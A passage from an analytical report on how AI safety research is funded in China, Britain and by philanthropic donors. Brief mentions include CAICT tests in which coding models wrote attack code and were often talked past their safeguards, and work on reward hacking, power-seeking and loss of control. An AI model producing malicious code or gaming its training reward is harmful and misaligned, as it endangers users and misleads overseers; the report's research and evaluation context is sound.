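The China Center for Information Industry Development is an odd member for a safety body, since it mainly promotes industry and has little connection with AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative help, or that officials may have wanted a member to speak for development as well as safety.

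CnAISDA has since taken on a somewhat larger public role. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese AI companies renewed a set of safety commitments under its name, with slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks. The commitments had originally come from CAICT, the ministry's telecommunications think tank. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, was missing from the second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

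CnAISDA should count for almost nothing in a comparison of spending, because it has no public budget and, as the contractor for MATS found, no staff of its own. France's INESIA has a similar structure, but the French government at least announced which offices would run it.

### What CAICT tests, and who might be paying

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) runs the most regular safety tests in China. It launched its benchmark in April 2024. For the 2026 round, it invited companies to register their products, planned the tests for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish the results (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, 2026).

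The tests show how broad the term *anquan* is. One category covers the models themselves, including how safely they write code. The others cover the platforms on which companies build models, applications such as AI smartphones, security tools that use AI, and AI infrastructure. A British or American institute would probably leave smartphones to another agency.

CAICT's tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu are much closer to what AISI does. The testers asked the models to write harmful code, rewrite existing code for malicious purposes and explain code. They rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When the testers used more advanced methods to get around the safeguards, the models refused less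 than 40% of the time. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports these results.

ChinAI points out that CAICT reports most of its results anonymously. A company choosing a coding model can learn that two of the 15 are dangerous, but not which two. Researchers elsewhere can still use the overall findings, but they can't check whether a particular developer has fixed its model.

The source of funding for these tests is not public. CAICT belongs to the ministry and works with an industry alliance to persuade companies to take part, so the money could come from the ministry, from registration fees or from both. If companies pay for their certificates, CAICT has a reason to keep them as customers, and anonymous results would help it do so. If the ministry pays, CAICT is in much the same position as AISI, which answers to a government and needs companies to cooperate.

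The authorities are working on another benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, July 2026) reported a state-led project on concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, both of which also worry customers.

### Companies and the price of entering the market

Chinese companies have a strong commercial reason to pay for the safety work that regulation requires. According to Lawfare, before they offer a generative AI service to the public, they must file documents on their training data, pass tests that cover 31 risks in five categories, and explain what they will do if the model produces forbidden content. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs this system. Lingua Sinica, a newsletter about Chinese media, reports that a substantial part of the regulator's tests checks whether models conform to the Communist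 Party's definitions of safety.

Regulation has thus made content control profitable. A company that improves its filters gets permission to sell its product, so it keeps a large share of the benefit. This work may occupy many researchers and computers, but it is commercial, and counting it as non-commercial safety research would make China appear to have solved the funding problem.

CAICT and Ant Group, a financial technology company, studied the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model writes out before it answers, and found sensitive content in 6% of cases. In October 2026, the briefs Concordia AI listed included one on how DeepSeek reduces reward hacking, in which a model scores highly in training without doing the task properly. Another was about limits to the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi models.

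Companies have been slower to act on promises that don't affect their products. In 2025 AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international safety commitments made in Seoul the year before had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was patchy too. No published figures show what any of these companies spends on safety research.

### What the money produces

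Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* reports are the best record of Chinese output on frontier safety. In the 2026 edition, published on 14 July, Concordia AI counted 57 papers for April 2026, up from around 36 for June 2025, and identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. In the 2024 report, it counted nearly 15 papers a month and 11 key groups.

Output has therefore nearly quadrupled in about two years. The earlier figure is a six-month average and the later one is for a single month, but monthly fluctuation can hardly explain the whole increase. These papers are a much narrower set than the thousands that the Emerging Technology Observatory counts each year.

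Research topics have also changed. In 2024 Concordia pointed to growing work on removing dangerous knowledge from models, on misuse in biology and chemistry, and on tests for power-seeking. By 2026, according to a column in Jewish World Review about the new report, official concern had moved from the content AI systems produce to the actions they take, as companies deployed more AI agents.

The large number of university groups suggests that ordinary public money for universities pays for much of this research, through salaries, doctoral stipends and general grants. That would explain how the number of papers grew so quickly when the 2026 calls offer so little money specifically for safety. It would also mean that no official decided how much China should spend on safety research.

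In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia produced the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, one of the clearest examples of work on severe risks. It sets out how developers should look for dangerous abilities, how much risk they should accept and what they should do when a model exceeds that level. The laboratory published it with results from its own tests of frontier models, which AI Frontiers considered to build on the best international practice. The state-backed laboratory spent its own staff time on risks well outside content control, and other developers can use the results for free.

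Concordia AI also runs a platform that tracks the risks of frontier models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It calls these evaluations independent, but it is not clear from its reports and newsletters who pays for them. This gap matters because much of what foreigners know about Chinese safety research comes from Concordia, which also takes part in that research.

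### What foreign foundations and Chinese donors can fund

A foreign foundation can legally pay for AI safety research in China, but only through approved routes. According to EconoTimes's summary, the Overseas NGO Law bars foreign non-profit organisations from carrying out or financing activities in China unless they register a representative office or file a temporary activity through a Chinese partner.

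If a foundation in California with no office in China wants to give $200,000 to a small safety group in Beijing, it must first find a Chinese partner willing to file the project. The money then passes through the partner's bank account, and the partner must keep separate records for it. A university can probably manage this. A few researchers who have just left their jobs may not find any institution willing to take the political and administrative risk for them, and the foundation can't pay them directly instead.

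Domestic charity is large enough to help pay for safety research. Tsinghua's Institute for Philanthropy and the data company Yishan estimated that Chinese charities received 151 billion yuan in money and goods in 2023, about 77% of it from companies. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan. If a thousandth of that went to AI safety, it would pay for about seven of NSFC's smaller grants in explainable AI. But the figures don't separate AI safety from other science, so outsiders can't tell whether the true share is higher or lower.

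Independent safety researchers in China appear to have very little funding. In an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, Nick Corvino wrote that they have "basically no money". He argued that the lack of philanthropy and the rules for non-profits push people into established institutions, since the main alternative is to sell safety services to paying customers. A 2023 amendment to the Charity Law also states that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party, which may discourage donors from backing a group that might criticise official policy.

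### Whether state direction protects the research or narrows it

State direction arguably gives Chinese researchers more stable support than American researchers get. NSFC's budget rose in 2026, while the American government proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's by more than half. The explainable AI programme has run for years. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated two of its earlier calls, the *Notice on the Release of the “Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects”* (2023) and the *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program*. A three-year NSFC grant also lasts three times as long as an award from AISI's small grants schemes or DARPA's AI Forge.

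This evidence is mostly about Chinese science, though, and much less about Chinese safety research. NSFC could run the explainable AI programme for another decade without funding any alignment projects. China also has fewer independent funders than the list of ministries, cities and laboratories suggests. In its annual notice to applicants, *关于 2026 年度国家自然科学基金项目申请与结题等有关事项的通告* (2026), NSFC says it works under the leadership of the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body. Singer and colleagues note that university presidents are generally Party officials too, so research priorities tend to follow national ones. If the leadership lost interest in AI safety, all these funders might cut back together.

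The evidence that state direction narrows the research is strongest for official tests and standards. CAICT itself said in its 2025 report that Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones pay more attention to frontier risks. It considered loss of control very severe but unlikely in the near term, and gave it medium-to-low priority for that reason. China's first national standards on AI security also dealt with current harms, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

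Security agencies have a large influence on what comes next. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reports that Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a new standards group whose vice-chairs include people from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency centre and a research institute of the police ministry. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for work on frontier risks before they arrive. A few days later, the standards committee published priorities that include safeguards for AI agents, but also personal data and chatbots that imitate people.

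University researchers seem much freer to choose their topics. Chinese scientists publish on deception by AI systems and on loss of control. A senior legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has argued in an academic journal that the government should have the power to halt AI development that threatens human survival. Official priorities may now be shifting toward these topics. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that the internet regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to AI's biological risks.

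It is harder to tell what Chinese researchers cannot publish. The national AI programme encourages teams to release their results as open source, and researchers at Peking University were able to name DeepSeek's R1 when they reported a flaw that made the model reason endlessly. Both examples concern technical faults, which are relatively safe to discuss. CAICT's anonymous results suggest that publication has limits, as does an interview with the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, who said that Chinese oversight of frontier AI relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on timely reports to the government. A dangerous model reported this way could be fixed without anyone outside the government and the company learning what was wrong with it.

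## Funds that pool government, company and charitable money

In a pooled fund, governments, companies and charities pay in first, and researchers then apply once. Britain's Alignment Project is the main example in AI safety. China's national AI programme instead requires research teams to find most of their own co-funding.

Pooling partly solves the problem of companies waiting for a rival to pay. In the earlier example of a $10 million study worth $10 million to each of ten companies, a company that pays alone only breaks even. If all ten pay $1 million, each ends up $9 million better off. But a company that stays out while the other nine pay is $10 million better off, so a voluntary pool will tend to be too small unless governments and charities add to it.

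### Who paid into the Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute launched the project in July 2025 with over £15 million. The project offered researchers grants of up to £1 million and a share of up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon Web Services, according to the government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Start-ups could also seek venture capital from private funders. In February 2026 new partners joined and the total rose by £12 million to £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

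| Type of backer | Joined by July 2025 | Joined by February 2026 | Amounts announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bodies and research organisations | AISI, UKRI, ARIA, Canada's AI safety institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) | Australia's AI safety institute | none |
| Companies | AWS, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft | AWS up to £5 million in credits; OpenAI £5.6 million |
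| Charities and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | none |

OpenAI's gift is 21% of the £27 million. The announcements don't break down the other £6.4 million added in February, or the original £15 million, by funder. It is also unclear whether the £15 million included Amazon's credits. If it did, the fund had at most £22 million in cash.

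Even the original £15 million (about $20 million) was large for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, which is also Transformer's main funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. However, AISI was not planning to spend the full £15 million in one year.

The Alignment Project is closer to a shared application process than to a single fund, because its partners don't all pay into one account. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reported that four Canadian researchers had won awards and that CIFAR's research programme funded Amii's own two projects. Companies that applied could receive venture capital in exchange for shares, while universities and charities received ordinary grants.

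### From 800 applications to 60 awards

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in eight countries. The success rate was at most 7.5%, about the same as for AISI's Systemic Safety Grants and the European call on testing general-purpose AI. The £27 million averages £450,000 per project, compared with a maximum of £200,000 under AISI's own schemes. If the total includes £5 million in credits, the average excluding credits is about £367,000.

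The AI Security Institute (AISI) made about 95% of its rejections at the first stage, when applicants had sent only a form with up to 1,200 words on the problem, the timetable and the budget. AISI's guidance, *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, allowed one week for this stage. If AISI kept to that schedule and 20 people shared the work, each would have judged eight proposals a day. That is feasible with such short forms, but it favours ideas that are easy to explain.

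AISI's research sponsors reviewed applications at this stage and then helped the shortlisted applicants for about four weeks, twice as long as in the Challenge Fund. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decisions. A proposal had to pass on five criteria: relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. Under the guidance on practical use, applicants were to consider the needs of industry or regulators. That test suits pure theory poorly, although AISI said it had no preference between theoretical and experimental work.

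Theoretical projects still seem to have done well among the winners. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Two Stanford researchers are working on a way to train models with more predictable results, which might also make training faster and so could interest companies commercially. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system that proposes and checks hypotheses, with a checker trained to have as little tendency as possible to act on its own.

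Bengio is also on the project's advisory board, which guides its research focus. AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, but the guidance doesn't explain how.

The length of a grant depended on who paid for it. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended 4 to 6 months for projects that AISI funded directly and 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. AISI's shorter period probably reflects its annual budget, because a project starting in late November would have had about four months before the financial year ended. Applicants said they couldn't hire anyone in the two weeks between signing an agreement and starting work. AISI replied that they could include recruitment in their timetables and that it would consider later starts.

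### OpenAI's gift and the choice of projects

OpenAI gave $7.5 million, and Renaissance Philanthropy helped administer the grant. OpenAI argued in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that AI companies are best placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of research. It wanted outsiders to pursue theory that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working on more capable systems. This argument is close to the economic case for outside funding, and OpenAI would benefit from the results.

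OpenAI also said that its money would not influence the selection process. This is easier to believe because reviewers had already assessed the proposals, and the gift allowed AISI to fund more of them. At £450,000 each, £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects. A second round would lack this protection, because AISI would have known from the start that OpenAI was a likely donor.

The project's rules allowed funders more influence over grant decisions than OpenAI said it had used. Each funder could review and score applications by its own criteria before the final decisions. That is reasonable for a Canadian agency that must spend its money on Canadian researchers. It would also let an AI company decline to fund a study of its own products, though other partners could still fund it.

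The Health Effects Institute, an American body that studies air pollution with government and industry money, has a firewall, which is a rule that keeps funders out of the choice of projects and the release of results. The Alignment Project had only part of one. AISI told applicants that any limits on publication would depend on the project and the source of the money, and that they should check with the funder before releasing results. Researchers kept the rights to their inventions but had to give the project a free, worldwide licence that it could pass on to others. If the project passed the licence on to the companies, they could use even unpublished results without paying.

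### The second round that did not open

When AISI announced the winners in February 2026, it promised to open a second round that summer. The government repeated the promise in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In March, the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* still said that applications were expected to reopen in the summer. By August, the institute's page *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, without giving a reason.

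There are three possible explanations, though there is no direct evidence for any of them. AISI's staff may have lacked time. Each funded project has a research sponsor at AISI and typically has monthly reporting calls, so 60 projects could mean 60 calls a month for researchers who also have their own work. AISI may also have lacked money, since it didn't receive its extra £120 million until October. The reorganisation of the centre of government in July may also have delayed decisions.

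AISI said it expected to run other academic grant programmes but didn't name a successor. In May its grants page had listed only the Challenge Fund and the closed Systemic Safety Grants. AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for a later round. The 41 shortlisted teams that missed out had spent weeks on full applications. If they had asked for anything like the average award, most of their proposals would need large cuts to fit within the Challenge Fund's limit.

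The project depended on AISI to continue, even though it had 16 backers and no single one had to provide most of the money. AISI ran the applications, supplied the sponsors and organised the reviews, so when it decided against a second round, the others had none to fund. They could have set up a new process themselves, but they would have had to find their own experts. Projects with signed agreements are much safer, and a two-year grant that started in early 2026 would run until early 2028. But the agreement is with the university and ends if the lead researcher moves to another one.

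In October, the chipmaker Nvidia promised to support British safety research with computing worth $250 million over five years, for academic groups that study the safety of AI agents, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). That is $50 million a year, or about £37 million, which is more than the whole Alignment Project. The computing could be very useful to groups that already have enough researchers, but it doesn't cover the salaries of new ones.

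### The companies' own pool

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund through the Frontier Model Forum, their safety association. The fund's total of more than $10 million also includes money from Schmidt Sciences, the investor Jaan Tallinn, and the McGovern and Packard foundations, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The amount each company gave is not public. Even if the four companies had paid the whole $10 million, they would have given an average of $2.5 million each, enough to employ about four safety researchers for a year at the $600,000 per researcher used in the 2023 estimate of company budgets.

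The partners chose an outside organisation, Meridian, to administer the fund. This keeps the companies further from individual decisions than if their own staff handled applications. But a funder can also limit research by deciding in advance what is eligible. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* restricted funding to research on models that companies had already deployed. This excluded tests of unreleased models, which need a company's help, and seems to have excluded theory about systems that don't exist yet.

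For the first round, in April 2024, the fund invited researchers to apply instead of holding an open competition. The grants paid for new ways to test what advanced models can do and how dangerous they are. A later call covered cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents.

The forum's page on the fund gives no total for the awards. The $764 million dataset of safety grants includes about $9 million from an industry fund, which is probably this one. If so, the fund has committed most of its original money. The last call listed on the page closed in January 2025, and researchers interested in a future round can only fill in a form. The fund appears not to be taking applications, although the forum has not announced that it has closed the fund.

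### The AI Biosecurity Lab and the price of a credit

Companies have promised much larger contributions to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. The government will provide £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic up to £200 million between them, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will join research projects and may provide access to its models.

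The companies' £200 million makes up two-thirds of the headline total, but none of it is cash, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. Taxpayers therefore provide all the announced money that can pay salaries or rent a laboratory.

Credits also usually cost the giver less than their face value. Suppose a company spends 40p to supply model use that it sells for £1. Then £100 million in credits would cost it £40 million if the lab used them all, and £20 million if the lab used half. The cost could be higher if the company is short of computing power and has to turn away paying customers. The credits are worth their full price to the lab only if it would otherwise have bought the same amount of service from that company.

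Only part of the lab's work is AI safety research. It will start by using AI to detect biological threats early and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, which would help equally against natural pathogens and those designed with AI. The wider biosecurity programme includes another £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). Counting all this as AI safety funding would make Britain's spending look several times larger than it is.

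The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee whose members may come from industry as well as universities and charities. The announcement named no director or start date and didn't say how long the £100 million has to last. It also gave no rules on who owns the lab's discoveries or whether the companies can see results before publication. These rules would matter most if the lab began to study whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's own models help people make biological weapons, because the companies have little reason to interfere with its first two tasks.

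### What each side gains

The main benefit of pooling for researchers is scale. The Alignment Project brought in economists and mathematicians who might never have applied to a small AI safety charity. Partners without alignment specialists could also use AISI's reviewers, which probably led to better choices than 16 separate competitions would have. A project that one funder dislikes can still get money from another.

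Companies gain recognition at little cost. By Olson's count, OpenAI has about 200 safety staff. At $600,000 each, they would cost around $120 million a year, and OpenAI's gift was about 6% of that. In return, the government named OpenAI and Microsoft in the headline of its February announcement, and the Deputy Prime Minister, David Lammy, called their support "invaluable".

There is little sign that company money influenced which projects were funded. LawZero's award is some evidence that it didn't, because LawZero's "safe-by-design" system is an alternative to the agents that AI companies are building. The greater risk is to AISI, which tests models that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily share with it and now also relies on both companies to support its grants. A dispute over a critical test result could threaten both its access to the models and the support for its grants.

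That risk grows with a company's share of the resources. If OpenAI left the Alignment Project, a later round of the same size would lose about a fifth of its money, which other backers might replace. Its departure from the Biosecurity Lab would remove a third of the lab's announced resources, and the lab's researchers might have to rebuild any tools that depended on OpenAI's models.

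## Philanthropic foundations and donors

Foundations and wealthy individuals can start or stop funding research faster than governments can, because few people have to agree. They don't need a vote in a legislature or a product that benefits from the results. This makes them well suited to funding research that has no buyer, but it also means a small number of people decide where most of the money goes.

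### What the largest donors give

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. Only part of this money goes to research, and MATS's *Coefficient Giving* puts the technical safety team's 2025 grants at more than $150 million.

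The 2024 total alone is well above the $90 million or so of government money counted for that year.

Some of the figures for other donors come from *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (July 2026), a guide for grant seekers. Its figures are based on the donors' own statements where possible and are otherwise guesses.

| Donor | 2025 | 2026 | Main way of choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion expected | staff look for grantees |
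| Longview Philanthropy | over $60 million | $177 million by June | advisers recommend grants to wealthy donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million, about 86% for AI | $20–40 million planned, all causes | several evaluators and an algorithm |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million planned | staff look for grantees |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million, a guess | open calls to researchers |

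The Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $6–12 million in 2026 to work on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, so it may give less to AI.

The listed donors gave about $505 million in 2025, based on Coefficient's own figure rather than the bulletin's estimate of $400 million. Coefficient gave about 70% of that total. Its projected share for 2026 is about 56%, or 65% without the OpenAI Foundation, which is only starting to give. These shares are approximate because some donors fund each other.

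Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Other donors provided over $200 million across all causes in 2025, more than double the year before, according to Coefficient's annual letter. Their contributions make its income more secure, but the same staff still choose the grants.

### Coefficient Giving and the programme officer

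Coefficient's staff find most of their grantees themselves. A team decides what it thinks the field needs, then looks for people who could provide it. If no suitable organisation exists, the team may help start one. A grantmaker then investigates the plan, the budget and the people. A typical grant now needs approval from only one other person.

Foundations can approve grants very quickly. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation, to help set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. By comparison, the European Commission's timetable for its call on testing general-purpose AI allowed about 13 months from publication to first payment.

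Coefficient's process favours organisations that can spend a lot of money, because staff time is its main constraint and a $200,000 grant can take nearly as much work as a much larger one. Coefficient recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for its work on AI control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The British Treasury added almost exactly the same amount to AISI's funding in October 2026.

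These grants are long and generous by the standards of public research funding, but programme officers may miss projects they haven't thought of. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that a funder who starts with a view of what should exist does well with ideas someone already has in mind, but that a rival approach, open applications, brings in projects nobody thought to ask for. Coefficient does run some open calls. In 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical research in 21 areas, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*.

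### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes Jaan Tallinn's money but asks other people to evaluate the applications. It calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". Twelve evaluators, known as recommenders, took part in 2025.

To reach the main round, an applicant almost always needs a small early grant, called a speculation grant, from one of the fund's other advisers. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one, according to the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.

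Each recommender then estimates how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant. This estimate, a marginal utility function, normally falls as the applicant gets more money. The recommenders discuss and revise their estimates. Tallinn similarly estimates how useful it would be to let each recommender direct more of the money. Software uses these estimates to simulate different ways of dividing the budget, and Tallinn can adjust the result.

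Suppose two recommenders can each direct $100,000. One gives a theory group 10 points for its first $100,000 and no other group more than 6. The other gives the theory group zero. A committee that averaged the scores would give it 5, and might fund a group that both recommenders scored at 6. Under the S-process, the first recommender can fund the theory group. If that recommender gives a second $100,000 for the group only 4 points, any further money goes elsewhere. This example is simplified, but it shows why the S-process tends to fund projects that one evaluator loves and others don't.

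The Survival and Flourishing Fund divided its 2025 recommenders into a main group of six and two groups of three, one focused on freedom and one on fairness, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The freedom group directed $14 million, or 41% of the total, although the fund had expected it to direct $2–4 million. The group accounted for $689,000 of the $706,000 recommended for a Prague research group that studies alignment in complex systems. The fund also averaged everyone's estimates to create an artificial recommender, which gives some weight to consensus.

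Most of the grants are for general support, so recipients can choose their own questions. By default, they must publish their results and software for free use. The main drawback for applicants is that a round takes six to eight months, and payment comes after that.

The total also depends on one person's giving. The amounts in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to about $42 million for the 2023 rounds, $24 million for 2024 (a fall of 43%) and $35 million for the 2025 round.

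### Schmidt Sciences and the open call

Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, works more like a public research funder. It publishes a research agenda and invites proposals, which its staff and outside reviewers judge. Its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced the program's first 27 projects, which averaged about $370,000 each.

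In its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences offered grants of up to $1 million, or $1–5 million and sometimes more for ambitious projects, over one to three years. The topics included why models learn goals that their developers didn't intend, and how people could oversee systems more capable than they are. Schmidt Sciences preferred proposals from several research groups working together. It also offered computing power, software engineers and credits for using companies' models.

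A call like this is more useful to professors with an established team than to people without a university or charity backing them. Companies can't lead projects, and the foundation won't fund research that advocates a particular law or policy.

Universities also have to accept low overheads, at most 10% of the award. A university that normally adds 50% to the cost of research would charge $450,000 in overheads on $900,000 of research. A $1 million award for that research would leave only $100,000 for overheads, so the university would have to find the other $350,000 itself.

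The awards are less secure than their length suggests. Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says that the foundation pays for a long project through a series of one-year gifts. The foundation doesn't guarantee the later gifts, which depend on progress towards the goals in the proposal. A three-year project therefore has to pass two reviews, and a theorist who spends the first year finding out that an idea doesn't work might have trouble with the first. The foundation makes exceptions where the law or a university's rules require several years' salary in advance.

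### What one refusal means

A refusal from Coefficient can hurt a small group much more than one from any other donor. For example, a team of five that costs $1 million a year and gets 70% of its income from Coefficient would have to replace $700,000 if its grant weren't renewed. That is 0.2% of what Coefficient committed in 2025, but 2% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round and 7% of Schmidt Sciences' first round. The S-process might not pay until the team has run out of money.

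Coefficient says it expects to keep turning down even good proposals so that it can concentrate on its most important bets. Other donors might still take a refusal as a sign that something is wrong with the applicant, since Coefficient has more staff to investigate applicants than they do. The applicant would then find it harder to raise money elsewhere, though there is no good measure of how often this happens.

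### The FTX collapse

The hardest test of donor funding so far was the collapse of FTX, the exchange behind the FTX Future Fund. Between February and August 2022, the fund made $18.7 million in named AI safety grants, or $32 million by a broader estimate. The smaller figure is roughly what the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed in all of 2022. One of the Future Fund's largest grants was $6.6 million to Redwood Research.

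FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Grantees lost any payments they were still waiting for, and some had to return money they had already received, including many grants made after mid-August. American bankruptcy law lets administrators try to recover certain payments made in the 90 days before a filing and, in some cases, gifts made in the previous two years.

An ordinary budget cut stops future payments, but a recovery claim can also require a group to repay money it has already spent. Suppose a group received $500,000 and spent $300,000 of it on salaries before the collapse. If the administrators demanded the full amount, the group would owe $500,000 and have only $200,000 of the grant left. To be safe from this, a group would have had to leave much of its grant unspent.

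The field recovered quickly from the loss of FTX's funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds grew from about $18 million in 2022 to $42 million in 2023, and the number of full-time workers at safety organisations nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025. Redwood, which also had money from Open Philanthropy, kept going. These figures suggest that donor funding can survive the loss of a major donor if others give more. They are much weaker evidence of what happened to individual researchers whose only grant came from FTX.

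### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund had donors and money when it closed in 2026. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. Many went to individuals and new projects that were too small for larger foundations. In July the bulletin warned applicants that the fund was in transition and payments might be late. The managers later decided to step down and close the fund.

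The outgoing lead of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) explained its closure in *Closing the LTFF*. The managers mostly worked part-time and thought they could do more good elsewhere. Some of the grants the lead most wanted to make, such as those to individuals, companies and projects close to political advocacy, also created legal risks for the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Over time the lead had become less willing to consider grants that would be difficult for the host.

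Up to three-quarters of the closed fund's remaining money will be distributed under its old managers' direction, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses the S-process for several donors and plans a grant round about every three months. The managers transferred to it almost all open applications whose applicants agreed. The remaining quarter, about $1 million, will go toward starting the Transformative AI Fund, which has full-time staff and will typically make grants below $150,000.

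Even so, the change interrupted a source of small grants. Giving What We Can, an organisation that recommends charities to donors, decided it couldn't use its assessment of the old fund to judge the new one. Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund too, so donors who relied on both funds need to find others.

The AI companies' own pooled fund had a similar problem. Its administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. In both cases, the donors could still give money, but the people who distributed it as grants stopped doing so.

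### How FAR.AI spreads the risk

Research groups can protect themselves by having several funders. FAR.AI, an American non-profit that studies weaknesses in AI systems, secured commitments of more than $30 million in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the AI Safety Fund as its main supporters. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, and said that varied funding would help it stay independent and survive changes in funding conditions.

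The five funders probably give less protection than five equal and unconnected ones would. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $919,000, about 3% of $30 million. The other amounts are not public, but the AI Safety Fund started with only a little over $10 million for all its grants, so one or two funders may provide most of the money. The funders are also connected. Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences both paid into the AI Safety Fund, and Open Philanthropy paid to set up CSET.

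FAR.AI could claim $719,000 of the $919,000 only if other donors also gave. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses these matching pledges to encourage groups to find more supporters. These pledges made up 28% of its 2025 recommendations, and applicants who accepted them got a boost in the evaluation. Groups that are good at fundraising benefit most, and a theorist with no other donors may never receive the money.

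### American money and European research

American donors provide most of this funding. Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences together gave about 71% of the $505 million counted for 2025. Tallinn and Macroscopic, a Swiss organisation, gave about 13%. Longview is British, but it distributes money from donors whose nationalities are not public. Coefficient's total may include some foreign money.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list shows where one European donor's money went. Groups based in Britain account for at least $2.8 million, or 8%, and groups in the EU for at least $1.6 million, or 5%. Most of the money for Britain went to policy groups, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The largest EU recipient was the research group in Prague. Most of the rest of the money went to American organisations.

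Coefficient also funds work in Britain. In January 2025 it recommended £845,790 for ARENA, a programme that trains engineers to do alignment research, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. Schmidt Sciences, one of the Alignment Project's backers, accepts applications worldwide, but a foreign institution may have to wait up to 90 days while an outside service checks that it is equivalent to an American charity.

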